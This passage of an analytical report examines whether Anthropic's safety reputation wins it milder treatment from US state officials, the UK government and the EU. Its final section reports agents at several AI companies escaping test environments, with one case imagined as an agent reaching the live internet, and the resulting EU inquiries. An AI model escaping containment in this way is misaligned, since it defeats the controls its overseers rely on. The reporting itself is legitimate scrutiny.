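The third demand would put figures on the conflict between Anthropic's promise to delay unsafe models and its need to pay its bills. If a three-month delay would cost it $10 billion in sales, for example, a pension fund would want to know whether Anthropic could still meet its obligations, and anyone worried about safety would ask whether it could afford the delay.

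The second demand suggests that the officials were not willing to take Anthropic's word that its governance protects safety from commercial pressure.

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had gone further in October. He urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic opened talks with him, as La República reported in *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026), but went ahead with the listing a month later. The talks don't seem to have changed Levine's mind, because in December he joined another effort to slow the company's entry into the stock market.

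In that effort, on 7 December, financial officials from five Democratic-run states asked Nasdaq and FTSE Russell, which compile major stock indexes, to delay adding Anthropic. Many pension and retirement funds automatically buy whatever shares an index contains, so adding the company obliges them to invest in it. Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) says the officials cited volatile trading after the index providers had fast-tracked SpaceX. Levine signed the letter to FTSE Russell.

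SpaceX had received a similar letter about its governance before its own listing. The signatories included Levine, Connecticut's treasurer and Maryland's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, who also backed the November demands on Anthropic (Comptroller of Maryland, 2026). The letter warned that public investors would have little power to hold the board to account, according to The Indian Panorama's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*. A group of state attorneys general also asked the federal securities regulator to examine OpenAI's planned listing for conflicts of interest, Bloomberg Tax's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported.

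On shareholder rights, these officials treated Anthropic much as they treated a rocket company that makes no comparable claim to put safety first. Anthropic's safety-first identity mattered more to the other demands, because the officials based their questions on the company's own warnings. New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, called the demands a minimum and said every AI company should show a commitment to transparency, safety and responsible governance before selling shares to the public. If the officials ask OpenAI only about shareholder rights before it lists, and not for the same risk plans and delay reports, Anthropic's warnings will have brought it extra scrutiny.

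### Britain's agreements and model tests

In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the British government issued a guide to safety processes for frontier AI developers. The first process it listed was "responsible capability scaling", which meant tying precautions to the risks of more capable models. The name and design are very similar to Anthropic's, but officials could also have taken the idea from the evaluators who later became METR.

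The AI Security Institute, which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before it existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to models for safety research. But *Politico* reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark told the newspaper that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic allowed it two months later, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

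Anthropic gives Britain this early access, so it is not a privilege for the company. Officials test the models because they don't want to rely on Anthropic's word. The institute has also reported results that embarrass the company, such as its findings about Mythos 5. Cooperation may still earn a developer some goodwill, but Anthropic's rivals have had the same opportunity.

| British arrangement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
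|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of early or priority access | June 2023 | June 2023 | June 2023 |
| Joint British and American report on tests before a model's release | November 2024 | December 2024 | None known |
| Partnership with the government | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |

Anthropic reached its partnership agreement with the UK government five months before OpenAI did. The two texts differ slightly in emphasis. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with the aim of fostering "responsible development and deployment", while its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) puts economic growth first in its introduction. Anthropic's reputation may have influenced this wording, but neither agreement entitles its company to favourable rules. DIGIT describes Anthropic's agreement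 as voluntary, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment* describes OpenAI's as voluntary and not legally binding.

OpenAI's agreement also covers infrastructure and information sharing with the AI Security Institute, according to MLex's *OpenAI, UK sign strategic partnership for AI infrastructure, security, justice* (2025). Critics called Google's partnership "dangerously naive" because it could make public services too dependent on private technology companies, DESIblitz (2025) reported. The government seems to have wanted several suppliers and to have given none of them exclusivity.

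Anthropic says Britain's technology department selected it to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for people looking for work. The company says the project "puts safety first". But an earlier experimental chatbot for the site used OpenAI's technology, so Anthropic is not the only AI company whose technology has been used for GOV.UK. If the department held a competition, its scores for the rival bids would show whether Anthropic won the work on safety, price or Claude's performance.

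In September 2024 Britain's competition regulator cleared Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic without an in-depth review. Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services* notes that the deal fell below the threshold for one. The regulator's test concerned the companies' British sales and market share, so Anthropic's mission could not have earned it milder treatment. The regulator later decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation either, though on different legal grounds.

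Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, which could show whether Anthropic gets more of their time than its rivals do. Meetings show only access, though, and the institute's agreements with each developer would reveal more about how much officials trust each company. If the institute had four weeks to test an OpenAI model but accepted three days for a comparable Claude model, and relied on Anthropic's own results for the rest, officials would be trusting Anthropic's word more than OpenAI's. Similar testing periods and access would suggest equal treatment.

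### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, publish summaries of their safety frameworks where necessary and report serious incidents.

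Anthropic announced that month that it would sign, which did not set it apart from its two closest competitors. OpenAI had announced the same ten days earlier, and Google followed nine days after Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Independent experts drafted the code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the drafters. These gave developers as a group better access than most other participants, which could give the industry a great deal of influence over the code without giving any one company special standing.

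The safety chapter had much in common with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it also included requirements that Anthropic's policy did not. It made harmful manipulation, in which a model is used to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, one of four risks that developers must assess. Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for it. The chapter also called for independent outside evaluators in many cases, while the version of Anthropic's policy then in force left much more of the testing to the company.

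Signing the code can bring a company milder treatment. The Commission has to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Signing therefore improves a company's standing with the Commission, but any developer can get the same benefit by signing.

The best evidence of who shaped the code would come from comparing the participants' written comments with successive drafts. If a sentence appeared only in Anthropic's comments and then in the next draft, that would show that the drafters had adopted its proposal. Accepting Anthropic's word on a factual claim, such as how long a safety test takes, after asking OpenAI to substantiate a similar one would be stronger evidence that they trusted Anthropic.

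### The Commission's questions about containment

Anthropic had signed the code but still faced questions about its agents' escapes from test environments. By mid-October 2026 the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, was questioning both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office had gained its enforcement powers only in August.

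The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has been more guarded in public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

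The companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the law goes that far. The exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, but a test in which an agent reaches the live internet by accident is hard to classify, because nobody planned it as a real-world test.

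If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. A fine based on that year could therefore reach $1.5 billion, more than the company's operating profit in its best quarter.

As far as outsiders can see, the Commission has so far treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. It asked both companies for information in the same month and is reportedly considering the same step against both. That counts against the idea that Anthropic's reputation for safety has earned it leniency in Brussels. The request for information also suggests that officials did not consider Anthropic's public explanation of the incidents sufficient, although a regulator might ask follow-up questions even of a company it trusted.

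Google and Meta also had containment failures over the summer, but Bloomberg's report concerned only Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission may have judged Google's and Meta's failures less serious, or it may have questioned those companies privately. If neither is true, the Commission has treated Anthropic more harshly than two larger companies, one of which refused to sign the code.

Comparing the Commission's information requests to Anthropic and OpenAI would show whether it set both companies the same deadlines, and whether it demanded the original logs from both or accepted a written summary from one. Its eventual decisions will be harder to compare because the incidents differed. A smaller fine for Anthropic would be a sign of special standing only if the Commission did not base it on less damage, a quicker report or better cooperation, since OpenAI could have earned a reduction in the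 same ways.
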